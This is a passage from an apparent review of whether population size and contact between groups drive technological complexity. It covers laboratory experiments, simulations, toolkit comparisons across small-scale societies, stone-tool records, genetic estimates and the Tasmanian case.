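| Kempe and Mesoudi, jigsaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Caldwell and Millen, planes | Only in a hurry | No | No clear difference |
| Fay and colleagues, planes | No | No | No, worse |

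Larger groups did better when learners could concentrate on one good example or combine parts of several. This pattern comes from looking back at five experiments, so it needs a test of its own. An obvious test would be to rerun the plane experiment and let students choose which planes to look at. Fay and colleagues point to an encouraging parallel in experiments where people invent a way of communicating and meet only one partner at a time. In those experiments, larger populations end up with systems that are easier to learn.

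### Partial contact can beat full contact

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) kept group size at six and changed only who could see whom. In the experiment, 144 students in Montpellier tried to mix a remedy for a virtual virus. They began with six ingredients, chose three at a time, and had 72 attempts.

Two of the 56 possible starting recipes unlocked a new ingredient, one opening path A and the other path B. The two paths were equally good. Each led to a second and then a third new ingredient, but no further by itself. To continue, a player had to combine the third ingredient from path A with the third from path B.

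In 12 groups, all six players saw everyone's recipes after every attempt. The other 12 groups were each split into three pairs. For the first 36 attempts, players in these groups saw only their partner's recipes. After that, they took turns visiting another pair for three attempts before returning to their own.

Six of the fully connected groups reached the end of path A and four reached the end of path B, but none reached both. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups reached both, and all seven then combined them.

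The scoring explains why full contact held people back. The best recipe from the starting ingredients was worth 48 points. Any recipe that used the first new ingredient received a bonus of about 43 points, so even a poor recipe on path A was worth more than the best recipe without it. If one of six connected players opens path A, the other five see the higher score and copy it, as players did within two attempts in almost 70 percent of cases. Someone could still look for path B, but they would give up points on every attempt until they found it, and they would give up more the further the group had got along path A. Copying is a sensible choice for each player, but when everyone does it, nobody has the other half of the combination when the group needs it. On average, these groups made their best recipe by attempt 35 and did not improve on it in the second half of the game.

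Players in the pairs copied in the same way, but a pair that had never heard of path A could easily start on path B. Isolation didn't guarantee that the pairs would take different paths. If three pairs each choose one of two paths at random, all three will choose the same one a quarter of the time, and that happened in three of the 12 groups. Isolation also lowered the partly connected groups' scores until the visits began.

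An earlier experiment by Mason and Watts had the opposite result. Their players searched a map for the most valuable spot, and better-connected groups did better. Derex and Boyd think the results differ because players could jump to any point on the map at any time, while an inventor usually has to go through the earlier steps first. Their argument is convincing for machines with many parts, but less so for tasks like finding the best stone in a valley, where a newcomer can walk straight to the right place.

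### How much separation is best

Learning was nearly effortless in the remedy game because a player could click on someone else's ingredient and see how to make it. Small groups therefore got the benefits of isolation without the risk of losing difficult skills. In *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) used a computer model that included this risk.

The simulations had 600 people, either all together or split evenly into 5, 10 or 60 groups, with occasional visits between groups. Every technology could lead to two better ones, and people made mistakes more often when copying more advanced technologies. To improve on a technology at level $C$, a person had to know at least $C^r$ different technologies. When $r$ is 1, a person only needs to know the technologies on the path to the current one. When $r$ is 1.3, someone working at level 5 needs about eight technologies, and when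 $r$ is 1.6 they need about 13, so they must have learned some from people who followed another path.

With $r$ at 1, the single group of 600 did best, as in the older models. With $r$ at 1.3, five groups of 120 did best, and with $r$ at 1.6, ten groups of 60 did. The 60 groups of ten never did best because they kept losing their advanced technologies. More frequent visits reduced the advantage of being split up, since groups then copied each other before they had developed anything different.

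Larger populations and partial separation can speed up innovation at the same time. In another set of simulations, *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* found that fully connected networks took about 65 percent longer to reach a key combination than the least structured of the partly connected networks. Larger populations took about 40 percent less time than smaller ones.

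The best amount of separation depends heavily on $r$, and Derex and Mesoudi say that too little is known about real rates of loss, invention and combination to tell where actual societies fall. Some historical evidence fits one part of the argument, that contact makes people more alike. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* found that, after the Second World War, openings in the board game Go were most varied when players belonged to many small communities, and became less varied as players gathered into fewer, larger ones. However, varied openings are not necessarily better ones.

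### From minutes to millennia

These experiments show that group size and contact can affect what people manage to make, even when the people are no cleverer. This evidence is useful because differences in climate, diet or history can always confound comparisons of real societies. However, the experiments provide very little evidence about how large the effect was in prehistory.

One reason is that the largest group had only 16 people, while the critical population sizes in Henrich's model run from hundreds to thousands. Even if going from 2 players to 16 helps a great deal, going from 500 toolmakers to 4,000 might not. The critical size also depends on how hard it is to learn a skill such as making a bow, and researchers can't measure that by giving students five minutes with a sheet of paper.

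Another reason is that the participants hardly had time to accumulate anything. In the experiment by Fay and colleagues, chains of eight people improved their planes slightly less than one person did in eight attempts. They advise caution about this comparison because the lone builders had more practice. Still, the chains made nothing that one person could not, and a single student could also finish the jigsaw in an afternoon.

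Some of the obstacles in the laboratory were probably smaller in real life. A young hunter has years to work out who the best hunter is and watch that person many times, so overload should matter less than it did for students with four paper planes. But Caldwell and Millen reasonably point out that even in a large population, one person can observe only so much.

Partial contact probably spread skills less easily in real life than in the laboratory. In the experiment, a visit lasting three attempts was enough to pass on a recipe, but Derex and Mesoudi note that people usually need repeated demonstrations and practice to learn a complex skill. A visitor might learn in a few days at a neighbouring camp that a better boat exists, but not how to build it. Derex and Boyd also doubt that bands of the same people stay apart long enough to develop very different technologies, so they expect the effect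 to come mainly from contact between peoples with different languages and customs. They predict that, among populations of the same size, those with more markers of group identity, such as distinctive ornaments, will have more complex technology.

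## Comparisons of tools and networks across small-scale societies

Researchers compare real societies of different sizes to see whether larger ones have more tools, or more elaborate ones, because nobody can run an experiment in which students spend years learning to make a bow. Anthropologists have used written descriptions of foragers, farmers and herders who made their own equipment. Population size predicts toolkits fairly well among farmers and Pacific islanders, but mostly not among foragers. This is a problem for the population size hypothesis, because everyone was a forager during most of the long delay.

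### Counting tools and their parts

Most of these studies use Oswalt's 1970s counts of tools and their parts, which include only the tools that people use directly to get food. *Risk of Resource Failure and Toolkit Variation in Small-Scale Farmers and Herders* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2012) describes his four categories. Instruments, such as digging sticks, are for food that can't run away or fight back, and weapons, such as harpoons, are for animals that can. Tended facilities, such as fish hooks, need someone to watch them, while untended facilities, such as deadfall traps, work without anyone present.

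He called the distinct parts of a tool technounits. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has 16. Toolkit richness is the number of kinds of tool a society has. Toolkit complexity is the total number of parts, or the average number per tool. A society with only the stick and the trap would have a richness of 2, a total of 17 parts and an average of 8.5.

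Researchers then use regression to test how well population, climate and other factors predict these counts. They usually take the logarithm of population, since in the models an extra hundred people matter more to a small group than to a large one.

The main rival to population is risk. Robin Torrence first argued that foragers who are short of time make specialised tools because such tools work better. Torrence later decided that the underlying cause was the danger of failing to get food. Specialised tools usually have more parts, so greater risk should raise both richness and complexity. It is hard to measure this danger for dozens of societies, so researchers use stand-ins such as rainfall or effective temperature, an index of warmth during the growing season:

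$$ET = \frac{18W - 10C}{W - C + 8}$$

Here $W$ and $C$ are the average temperatures of the warmest and coldest months, in degrees Celsius. A tropical site where these averages are 27 and 25 degrees scores 23.6, while an Arctic coast where they are 5 and −30 degrees scores 9.1. Researchers treat a lower score as a sign of higher risk.

### Islands in the Pacific and around Australia

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the marine foraging tools of ten Pacific island populations around the time of early European contact. Earlier studies used groups on continents and lacked data on how much contact those groups had, so Kline and Boyd did not think those studies tested the models at all. On islands, the sea makes it easier to tell where one population ends and another begins.

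Malekula, the smallest population, had 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii, the largest, had 275,000 people and 71 kinds. On logarithmic scales, the correlation between population and the number of kinds of tool was about 0.8. Each doubling of population was associated with about 20 percent more kinds of tool. Larger populations also had more parts per tool, and both results held when Kline and Boyd allowed for risk and for how thoroughly ethnographers had studied each place.

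Hawaii had more than 15 times as many people as the next largest population, and one unusual case can easily distort a sample of ten. But the correlation between population size and the number of tools is still about 0.7 without Hawaii.

Contact seemed to matter too. Kline and Boyd rated each population's contact with others as high or low. Four of the five high-contact populations had more tools than their size would predict, and four of the five low-contact ones had fewer. Yap, with under 5,000 people and high contact, had 43 kinds of tool, while Manus, with 13,000 people and low contact, had 28. This pattern would be expected if islanders learned from their neighbours, but a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in ten.

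Oswalt's counts also bear on Tasmania, the case that inspired Henrich's model. Henrich had contrasted a Tasmanian toolkit of about 24 items with mainland toolkits that included "hundreds" more. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the "demographic turn" in Palaeolithic archaeology*, traced this contrast to a rough guess that combined the tools of several mainland tribes. Systematic counts of food-getting tools show a much smaller gap:

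| Aboriginal group | Kinds of tool | Total parts |
|---|---|---|
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 |
| Pitapita | 15 | 63 |
| Groote Eylandt | 13 | 32 |
| Tiwi | 11 | 14 |
| Tasmanians | 11 | 15 |

Collard and colleagues conclude that the Tasmanians were at the low end of the range but not outliers. They are right that Henrich exaggerated the contrast. However, the Tasmanians averaged 1.4 parts per tool, against 2.5 to 4.2 in the top three groups. The only other group with such simple tools, the Tiwi, also lived on islands and had little contact with the mainland. The table is still compatible with an effect of isolation, though five groups are too few to separate isolation from climate or diet.

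### Foragers and the risk of going hungry

In 2005 Mark Collard and two colleagues tested four explanations for differences in toolkits among 20 forager groups from around the world: risk, diet, mobility and population size. Only the proxies for risk predicted how rich and complex the toolkits were. Dwight Read reanalysed the same groups with other statistical methods and found that risk mattered most and mobility somewhat. He too found no effect of population size.

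*Risk, mobility or population size?* (Collard, Buchanan and colleagues, 2013) is the largest forager study. It compared 85 groups in western North America using a list of 99 items and techniques of every kind, only 22 of which had to do with getting food. Groups had between 20 and 53 of the 99, and those with less rain in the driest month tended to have more. Larger groups had slightly fewer, though this was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The rainfall result persisted after controlling for language family and for whether a group had specialist traders.

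This is decent evidence for the risk hypothesis, but rainfall in the driest month accounted for only 13 percent of the variation between groups. Rainfall is also an imprecise measure of risk, because a long dry season affects both what people need to make and how likely they are to go hungry.

The risk hypothesis, which predicts more elaborate toolkits in riskier environments, has also failed a test among foragers. Collard and colleagues acknowledge that one of their earlier studies found no more elaborate toolkits among peoples of the Pacific Northwest's inland plateau than among those of the coast, though the plateau seemed riskier. They suggest that risk matters most when the differences in risk are large. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* therefore goes too far in claiming that all the data on foragers' tools support the hypothesis.

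Read's *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) describes two Inuit groups in Greenland that had complex tools even though each had only a few hundred people to learn from. This is a serious problem for any simple link between population size and technology. But one of these groups, the Polar Inuit, stopped making kayaks and bows after an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older people, and started again only when migrants from Baffin Island arrived in the 1860s. A group of a few hundred people could evidently use complex tools, but sometimes needed outside help to recover those it had lost.

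### Farmers and herders

The pattern reverses among farmers and herders. In the 2012 study, Collard and colleagues tested the risk hypothesis on 45 such groups, using latitude, elevation, rainfall, effective temperature and the number of insect crop pests. None of the five variables predicted richness or complexity, and together they accounted for only 4 percent of the variation in richness. Farming is not obviously safer than foraging, and the study cites work suggesting that farmers face a similar risk of food shortage, or a higher risk of starvation.

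Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, then tested the effect of population size in 40 of the same groups. Population alone accounted for 27 percent of the variation in toolkit richness and 39 percent in complexity. Rainfall and effective temperature added almost nothing. The finding is more persuasive because the same researchers had repeatedly failed to find such an effect in foragers. It is not wholly independent of Kline and Boyd's study, since both include the peoples of Malekula, Tikopia and Chuuk, but Kline and Boyd looked only at marine tools.

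### Why foragers and farmers might differ

Collard and colleagues suggest that how people get their food may determine whether population or risk affects their tools more, with population mattering more for farmers and risk for foragers. This describes the contrast but doesn't explain it, because the models of skill loss apply to farmers' tools as well as foragers' tools.

They also suggest that foragers may have stronger norms about sharing information. If everyone in a small group teaches freely, the group loses less by being small. This could well be true, but it would support the idea behind the population size hypothesis, because sharing increases the number of people a learner can learn from.

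They also suggest that population might start to matter only above roughly 12,000 people, the size of the largest forager group in the earlier study. Many farming groups were much larger. Henrich's model gives no reason to expect such a threshold, because in the model every doubling of the population has the same effect on skill. The Pacific data do not fit the idea well either. Seven of Kline and Boyd's ten populations had fewer than 12,000 people, and among those seven the correlation between population and number of tools is still nearly 0.7, though seven cases are too few to establish much.

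Another reason is that the farming populations run from the low thousands to tens of millions, a much wider range than that of the forager populations. The same underlying effect is easier to detect statistically across a wider range.

Very large populations may also have more tools because people specialise. A society the size of Korea can support full-time potters, smiths and boatbuilders. Henrich and colleagues agree that specialisation matters but do not regard it as a separate cause. They argue that people specialise because there is too much know-how for one person to learn, and that this know-how grew with population and contact. If they are right, controlling for specialisation would remove part of the effect of population and contact that researchers want to measure.

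### Headcounts and the people who share knowledge

Henrich and colleagues reject the forager results mainly because of how the researchers measured population. The models use the effective cultural population, but the forager studies used headcounts. Nearly all of these headcounts came from one compilation by the archaeologist Lewis Binford, who recorded the number of people to whom an ethnographer's description applied. A figure could therefore depend partly on how far the ethnographer was willing to generalise.

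Foragers learn from people outside their own camp. *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates* (Hill, Wood and colleagues, 2014) used interviews to study contact among the Ache of Paraguay and the Hadza of Tanzania, covering 1,201 pairs of adults living in 62 bands. Each year, two randomly chosen adults had a 5 to 29 percent chance of interacting, depending on the kind of cultural or cooperative interaction. The researchers estimated that, at those rates, a man would see more than 300 other men make tools in his lifetime.

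The groups in western North America were also in close contact. The Yurok, Karok and Hupa of northern California shared a currency of shells traded from British Columbia, and baskets and bows had spread across much of the region. Even so, the 85-group study treated these peoples as separate cases. It also included nine Shoshone groups, although Henrich and colleagues note that Shoshone groups intermarried, formed raiding alliances and met for yearly rituals. If all nine drew on one pool of knowledge, they should have had similar technology whatever their individual populations, and they would be closer to one data point than to nine.

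Even rare contact between groups may increase the number of tools a small group has. Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size*, simulated a group of 200 people who invented and lost tools. The group settled at 40 tools when alone, but it had about 135 when someone crossed between it and a neighbouring group of 400 once in several hundred time steps. An isolated group would have needed about 370 people to have as many. About 55 of the 135 tools were unique to the smaller group, partly because the larger group later lost some of the tools it had passed on. Visitors in the simulation carried their home group's entire toolkit, which few real visitors could do. If each brought only a tenth of it, about ten times as many visitors would be needed for the same effect.

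Ben-Oren and colleagues conclude that population size should predict toolkits only among groups that are very isolated or have similar amounts of contact with other groups. This would be hard to check, because an ethnographer might easily miss one important visit in several generations.

The headcounts are also doubtful. Henrich and colleagues compared Binford's figures for 15 groups with another researcher's, and the two agreed on only one group. Binford put the North Foothills Yokuts at 360 people, and the other researcher put them at 3,900. For the Mono Lake Paiute, the figures were 170 and 7,032. On a logarithmic scale, the two sets of figures correlate at about 0.3, or about 0.65 without the Mono Lake Paiute. If the true correlation between population and tools were 0.5, and recorded headcounts correlated with real ones at 0.65, researchers would expect to find a correlation of only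 about 0.33.

Random errors in population counts tend to weaken a correlation rather than reverse it, yet larger groups in the 85-group study had slightly less technology. Inaccurate counts alone are therefore not enough to defend the population size hypothesis. Its supporters must also argue that contact between groups made the size of each group nearly irrelevant.

Collard and colleagues reply that similar headcounts did show an effect among farmers. Henrich and colleagues answer that the farming figures differ because they mostly cover whole ethnic groups with their own languages, territories and marriage customs, and several of the groups live on islands. This is persuasive, because the population of a small and remote island like Tikopia is a much better guide to how many people each person there can learn from than the population of one Shoshone group among many is for its members.

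Collard and colleagues also argue that islanders were less isolated than they seem, because Pacific peoples went to great lengths to visit and trade with one another, while neighbours on a continent were often enemies. In their North American sample, groups that lived close together were no more alike in their number of technological traits than groups far apart. Henrich and colleagues object that similar numbers of traits don't show similar technology, since two groups with 30 traits each might have none in common. They cite Jordan and Shennan, who studied many of the same peoples and found that neighbours did have more similar technology, even after allowing for the environment.

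The hardest objection for supporters to answer is that, in several of the forager studies, people had more elaborate technology in less productive places. Effective population could explain this only if it were larger in those places, but Collard and colleagues point out that forager populations are denser where there is more food. One possible answer is that people in less productive places travel further and keep up ties over a wider area, so each of them can learn from more people despite the low density. To test this, researchers would need to measure contact and technology in the same groups.

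### Counting the tests

Collard and colleagues looked for studies that had tested population size alongside at least one other explanation, and found eight:

| Societies | Sample | Explanation the researchers favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific islanders | 10 groups | Population |
| Farmers and herders worldwide | 40 groups | Population |
| Foragers worldwide | 20 groups | Risk |
| The same foragers, reanalysed | 20 groups | Risk, with some effect of mobility |
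| Foragers worldwide | 49 groups | Risk |
| Foragers in western North America | 85 groups | Risk |
| Foragers in central California | About 950 to 700 years ago | Changing payoffs from fishing |
| Foragers in Texas | 13,000 to 400 years ago | Risk, measured by global temperature |

Six of the eight studies went against the population size hypothesis. Henrich and colleagues reply that the three worldwide forager studies use the same or very similar data, and that the California study contains no empirical test.

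The second complaint is a little harsh. As their population density fell, the Californian foragers switched from nets to hooks and lines, which caught less food for the time spent. The researchers reasoned that people who had forgotten how to fish with nets would have gone back slowly to an older method, but the change was quick and the hooks were new. This is a reasonable argument against a loss of skill, but it concerns one change in one place.

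The tally is three to two if the worldwide forager studies count as a single test and California is left out. Henrich and colleagues would also add studies from outside the tally, which found that languages with more speakers tend to have a slightly larger number of distinct sounds, that larger Polynesian populations gain words faster and lose them more slowly, and that larger cities are more innovative. These findings make a general effect of population more plausible but do not directly concern foragers' tools. None of the forager studies in the tally found an effect of population.

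These results would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis if they came from isolated groups whose populations had been stable, since Aoki's models predict a weaker link when populations have recently grown or shrunk. They also don't show that population is unimportant to foragers in general. *Expanding the causal menu* uses the example of lighting a fire. The fire needs oxygen, but striking the match explains why it started when it did, because the oxygen was already there. Similarly, if most living foragers can learn from several hundred people, differences in risk could explain most of the differences between their toolkits, even though all of them would lose skills if they were cut off. Comparing these groups with each other would not reveal that effect, because all of them are connected.

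### Layered camps

Andrea Migliano and colleagues gave small wearable sensors to Agta foragers in the Philippines and BaYaka foragers in the Congo Basin to record who spent time near whom. In *Hunter-gatherer multilevel sociality accelerates cumulative cultural evolution* (2020), they simulated the invention and spread of plant remedies over networks recorded this way. They modeled the simulation on Derex and Boyd's laboratory game, in which players must develop two separate lines of remedies and then combine them.

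These foragers live in families, which form camps within a wider region. *The origins of human cumulative culture*, a later review by Migliano and Lucio Vinicius, describes how people connect these groups. Camps contain many unrelated people, couples can live with either partner's relatives, and families often move between camps.

A new remedy spreads quickly within a family or a camp but takes longer to reach other camps, so people elsewhere have time to improve a different one before a move or a visit brings the two together. As in the laboratory game, partial contact worked better. The simulated foragers made the final remedy sooner on their real networks than when the same number of people were all in contact with one another.

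The simulation is better evidence about the shape of forager networks than about how their medicine developed. Migliano and colleagues measured the contacts but invented the remedies and the rules for combining them, and those rules favour groups that explore more than one path. The comparison with full contact is also somewhat artificial, since no forager population has ever been fully connected. Comparing two isolated camps with two that exchange members would be more relevant in practice, and the older models already predict that exchange helps.

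Difficult skills may also spread more easily when people move between camps than when they only visit briefly. Someone who marries into another camp can spend years learning from its best boatbuilder. But frequent moves also make camps more alike, which leaves fewer separate lines of technology to combine. If networks like those of the Agta already existed 100,000 years ago, small and scattered camps could have kept far more know-how than we would expect from their size, and low population density would explain less of the long delay.

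## Stone tools, ornaments and the timing of change before farming

Studies of living foragers can show how contact preserves know-how, but only archaeology can show when technology changed and whether population changed first. If small populations or poor contact limited technology, population growth or wider contact should come before better tools. The archaeological record is incomplete, and archaeologists have long disagreed about whether it shows one sudden change or many small ones.

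### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Stone lasts when wood and hide rot, so stone tools give the longest record of human technology. *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began* (Paige and Perreault, 2024) measures that record by counting the distinct steps in making a tool. Paige's earlier dissertation, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (2022), explains the method. Paige listed 33 possible steps, such as striking with a hard hammer, turning the stone to strike from another side, or heating it so it flakes more easily. Paige then read published descriptions of tools from dated sites and recorded which steps the makers had used, following written rules about what counted as evidence for each.

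A high number of steps is interesting only if a person could not reach it alone, so the comparison needs a baseline. Chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo use up to six steps to make and maintain a brush-tipped probe for catching termites, including splitting the stem, fraying the end and clipping it to length. Cracking nuts with a hammer and anvil takes two steps. In one experiment, a person struck flakes from randomly chosen points on a stone, and the most complex result took five steps.

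According to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*, the 2024 study covered 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, and those from before 1.8 million years ago had two to four steps. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives four to seven steps for the period between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 after that. Tools were significantly more complex than the baseline only in this last period.

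More recent sites are also more numerous, and the longest sequence in a larger sample will tend to be longer even if nothing has changed. Paige's dissertation included 12 sequences from before about 800,000 years ago and 44 from later. But the median length also rose, from five steps in the early group to ten between about 770,000 and 12,000 years ago, and a larger sample alone would not raise the median.

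The date is less certain than the increase. In the dissertation, Paige had put the crossing at about 1.8 million years ago, based on a seven-step sequence from Nyabusosi in Uganda, one step more than the chimpanzees. Paige also estimated that complexity began to build up faster between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago, a range too wide to distinguish a sudden jump from a slow acceleration.

Even so, the ratchet was probably working before *Homo sapiens* existed. Neanderthals seem to have shared it, since their tools in the dissertation took a median of 10.5 steps to make, against 10 for those of modern humans before the end of the ice age. The samples are small, with six Neanderthal sequences and 11 modern human ones. The longest modern human sequence had 15 steps and the longest Neanderthal one had 13, but the groups did not differ significantly overall. After the ice age, the modern human median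 rose only to 11.5. By then people were putting much of their ingenuity into other materials, such as pottery and later metal, so the number of steps in stoneworking is a poor measure of the acceleration that came with farming.

The long period of little technological change before 600,000 years ago may have had little to do with population. Handaxes, large cutting tools flaked on both sides, kept the same basic form for about 1.5 million years. *The acheulean handaxe* notes that people who copy an object by eye typically miss its size by 3 to 5 percent, and these errors should have compounded into large differences. Handaxes vary less in size than that, so genes may have partly determined their form. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* likewise finds only a weak case that the first toolmakers copied know-how from one another.

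The Oldowan is an early industry of simple stone flakes. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap in its African record long enough to suggest that hominins had forgotten how to make them. If hominins living in small groups kept this skill for more than a million years, it was either easy to reinvent or could survive in a very small population. Small numbers matter more when there are difficult skills to lose, which Paige and Perreault's evidence suggests was mainly in the last 600,000 years.

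### One late switch or a long build-up

The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that a genetic change about 50,000 years ago reorganised the brain, perhaps giving people fully modern language, and that art, ornaments and the spread out of Africa followed. In 2000 Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that the change only looked sudden because researchers had focused on Europe. They found that in Africa, blades, grindstones, pigments, bone tools and long-distance exchange appeared at different places and times over more than 200,000 years.

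A newer list of dates makes it possible to check both views. Colagè and d’Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, dated the first well-established appearance of 103 cultural traits, from stone hammers to number symbols. Sorted by date, the traits look like this:

| Years ago | New traits | New traits per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million–2 million | 11 | 0.8 |
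| 2 million–600,000 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 600,000–400,000 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 400,000–200,000 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 200,000–100,000 | 11 | 11 |
| 100,000–50,000 | 25 | 50 |
| Last 50,000 | 27 | 54 |

About three-quarters of the traits are more than 50,000 years old, which supports McBrearty and Brooks, but they accumulated unevenly. Twenty traits appear between 80,000 and 64,000 years ago, including bows, bone awls, poison and perforated beads. Only three appear in the next 19,000 years. Another 19 appear between 45,000 and 35,000 years ago, including eyed needles and most kinds of art, and then just three more before the end of the ice age.

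The size of these bursts depends on how finely the researchers divided the traits. Eight of the 19 traits in the second burst are kinds of art, with separate entries for painting in one colour and painting in several. The dates can also differ widely between studies. Colagè and d'Errico date barbed bone points to 95,000 years ago, while Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, dates them to at least 800,000 years ago.

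Older objects are less likely to survive, which could make any build-up look steeper than it was. Colagè and d'Errico cite a study by Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, who tested whether this could explain the rapid increase in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago and concluded that it could not. Klein was therefore right that something changed around then.

Klein's explanation has fared worse. Colagè and d'Errico also worked out the simplest kind of teaching that would reliably pass on each trait, from letting a learner watch at a distance, to guiding the learner's hands, to explaining a task without performing it. They scored each trait using experiments, accounts of traditional societies and studies of other primates, then revised the scores after consulting specialists. They concluded that people could give explicit explanations, perhaps with both gestures and words, by at least 600,000 years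 ago. They placed the tipping point for modern language between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago.

If that is right, modern language appeared too early for Klein's mutation to have produced it. However, the conclusion depends on present-day judgements of how hard an ancient skill is to teach, and a child who watched a skill every day may have learned it without words, even if it seems to need them. The agreement with Paige and Perreault on 600,000 years ago also adds less support than it seems to, because both studies draw on much of the same record of stone tools.

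Even during the later burst, tools did not all improve together. In *Delayed increase in stone tool cutting-edge productivity at the Middle-Upper Paleolithic transition*, Kadowaki, Wakano and colleagues (2024) found that the amount of sharp edge people in southern Jordan got from their stone increased late. Klein's date still marks a real increase in art and ornaments, but a single change in the brain now looks like a poor explanation for it. McBrearty and Brooks's case for early African innovation has held up well, though the record contains two large bursts, so "gradual" does not quite describe it.

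### Behaviours that vanished and came back

During the lull between the bursts, ornaments, engravings and other markers of modern behaviour seem to disappear from the African record. They vanish around 75,000 years ago and return 15,000 to 35,000 years later, depending on whose dates one uses. A mutation that made people better at learning would not explain this gap, because its effect would not have stopped for 600 generations or more and then resumed.

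Someone who favours a genetic explanation could reasonably say that the mutation was necessary but that people also needed the right conditions to use it. The mutation must then have existed before the behaviours first appeared, much earlier than Klein proposed. As with the match and the oxygen in *Expanding the causal menu*, only something that changed between two dates can explain a difference between them. If people had the same brains before, during and after the gap, the mutation cannot explain it.

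Some of the gap may be due to poor preservation. Colagè and d'Errico cite work by Stibbard-Hawkes on present-day African foragers, who have fully modern minds but may leave little lasting trace of symbolic behaviour because they move often and use materials that decay. For example, a group that switched from shell beads to seed beads would seem to have given up ornaments.

Population swings could produce a real gap if population fell below the critical size for some skills and later recovered, but the direct evidence for such swings is poor. Collard and colleagues describe a study in which Klein and Teresa Steele used the size of shellfish in South African sites as a measure of population. When more people gather shellfish, fewer shellfish have time to grow large, so the discarded shells are smaller. The shells did not change size until the Later Stone Age, which began roughly 50,000 years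 ago, so population apparently did not rise and fall with the earlier innovations. Another study found that the Upper Palaeolithic in Upper Egypt began when population density was very low.

Klein had a rival theory to defend, but the shellfish are still good evidence against large changes in the number of people on that coast. They are weaker evidence about contact between groups. Premo and Kuhn simulated a population in which small groups often died out and their inventions were lost, and found that such losses could hold back cultural complexity. Beads and bows could therefore disappear from the record after a run of local extinctions, without much change in the total population or any sign in the shellfish. Archaeologists have few ways of detecting such extinctions, so this version of the population size hypothesis is hard to test.

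### Testing Powell's dates against genes

Powell and colleagues made a testable prediction. They used genetic data to estimate population density in Europe at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic, then worked out when other regions reached the same density. If density was the limiting factor, the full range of modern behaviour should have appeared in each region at about that time.

According to Collard and colleagues, the two dates agreed for the Levant and for Africa on both sides of the Sahara, but they were far apart for central, northern and southern Asia. The estimates for sub-Saharan Africa also did not fall below the threshold while the behaviours were missing.

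Vaesen and colleagues object that this was the wrong test, because the model predicts that skill should rise whenever a population grows, not only when it passes a particular density. When they compared the archaeology with the dates at which each population started to grow, they found mismatches in sub-Saharan Africa, Australia and most of Asia. Their objection is only partly fair. Looking for a threshold makes sense, because in these models a skill of a given difficulty does have a critical population size. But that size is the number of learners in contact, which can differ between populations of the same density.

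A later whole-genome study estimates that modern behaviour first appeared in Africa between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, while populations were shrinking, and reached Europe when the population was at a historic low. If these estimates are right, Powell's European benchmark is badly wrong.

Population estimates from whole genomes may also be wrong. Powell's team used estimates from a single stretch of DNA, which records only one of the many family trees in a population's past. Whole genomes contain thousands of these trees, but researchers still have to infer population size from how long ago people's copies of a gene had a common ancestor. When a population splits into groups that rarely intermarry, those common ancestors lie further back, and the method can mistake this for growth. It can also mistake later mixing between the groups for a decline. The apparent shrinkage in Africa could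 therefore partly reflect increased contact, which should improve technology under Powell's model.

Genetic dates also depend on the assumed mutation rate. If the assumed rate is 20 percent too high, an event that happened 90,000 years ago will seem to have happened 75,000 years ago, and that 15,000-year error is as long as the whole African period in question. The European figure is also a poor guide to how many people lived in Europe when the Upper Palaeolithic began, because it comes from the genomes of living people, most of whose ancestors arrived long afterwards.

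The archaeological evidence also introduces errors into the comparison. The earliest known example of a behaviour gives only its minimum age, and these dates are probably more accurate for well-studied regions like Europe than for Central Asia. Treating modern behaviour as a single unit also obscures that its parts appeared separately.

Ancient DNA helps with some of this because it comes from people who lived at the time. It can show whether someone's parents were closely related, which indicates how small the local pool of partners was, and whether newcomers replaced an earlier population, but not how many people there were. It is also scarce where it would be most useful, because the key events happened in Africa and DNA decays quickly in warm climates. Another limitation is that DNA is evidence of who had children together, whereas the models depend on who learned from whom. Ancient southern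 Africans received no detectable genes from elsewhere for most of their history, but they could have learned skills such as bow-making from outsiders without having children with them.

### What Tasmania lost

Tasmania, which became an island at least 10,000 years ago, has been the standard example of a population that lost technology through isolation. In the 1960s the archaeologist Rhys Jones excavated heaps of discarded shells in the north-west of the island and found no fish bones in layers less than about 3,500 years old. Bone points disappeared around the same time. Jones suggested that a small population, isolated for thousands of years, had forgotten how to fish and lost many of its tools, perhaps even the ability to make fire.

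Estimates of Tasmania's population when the British colonised it in 1803 range from about 3,000 to 15,000. Henrich used 4,000 and assumed that about a fifth of them would have been learning any one craft. The same fraction of the full range gives 600 to 3,000 learners, so the critical skill level would be uncertain even if the archaeology were not in question.

Archaeologists dispute most of the losses. Collard and colleagues say that bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians are definitely known to have given up. Whether they gave up fishing is also disputed. Taylor pointed to historical records suggesting that some Tasmanians were eating fish when Europeans arrived. Bassett argued from the size and species of the fish bones that they came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians might never have fished at all. Collard and colleagues acknowledge problems with both arguments.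 Henrich replied to Bassett that never having taken up fishing would be as puzzling as giving it up.

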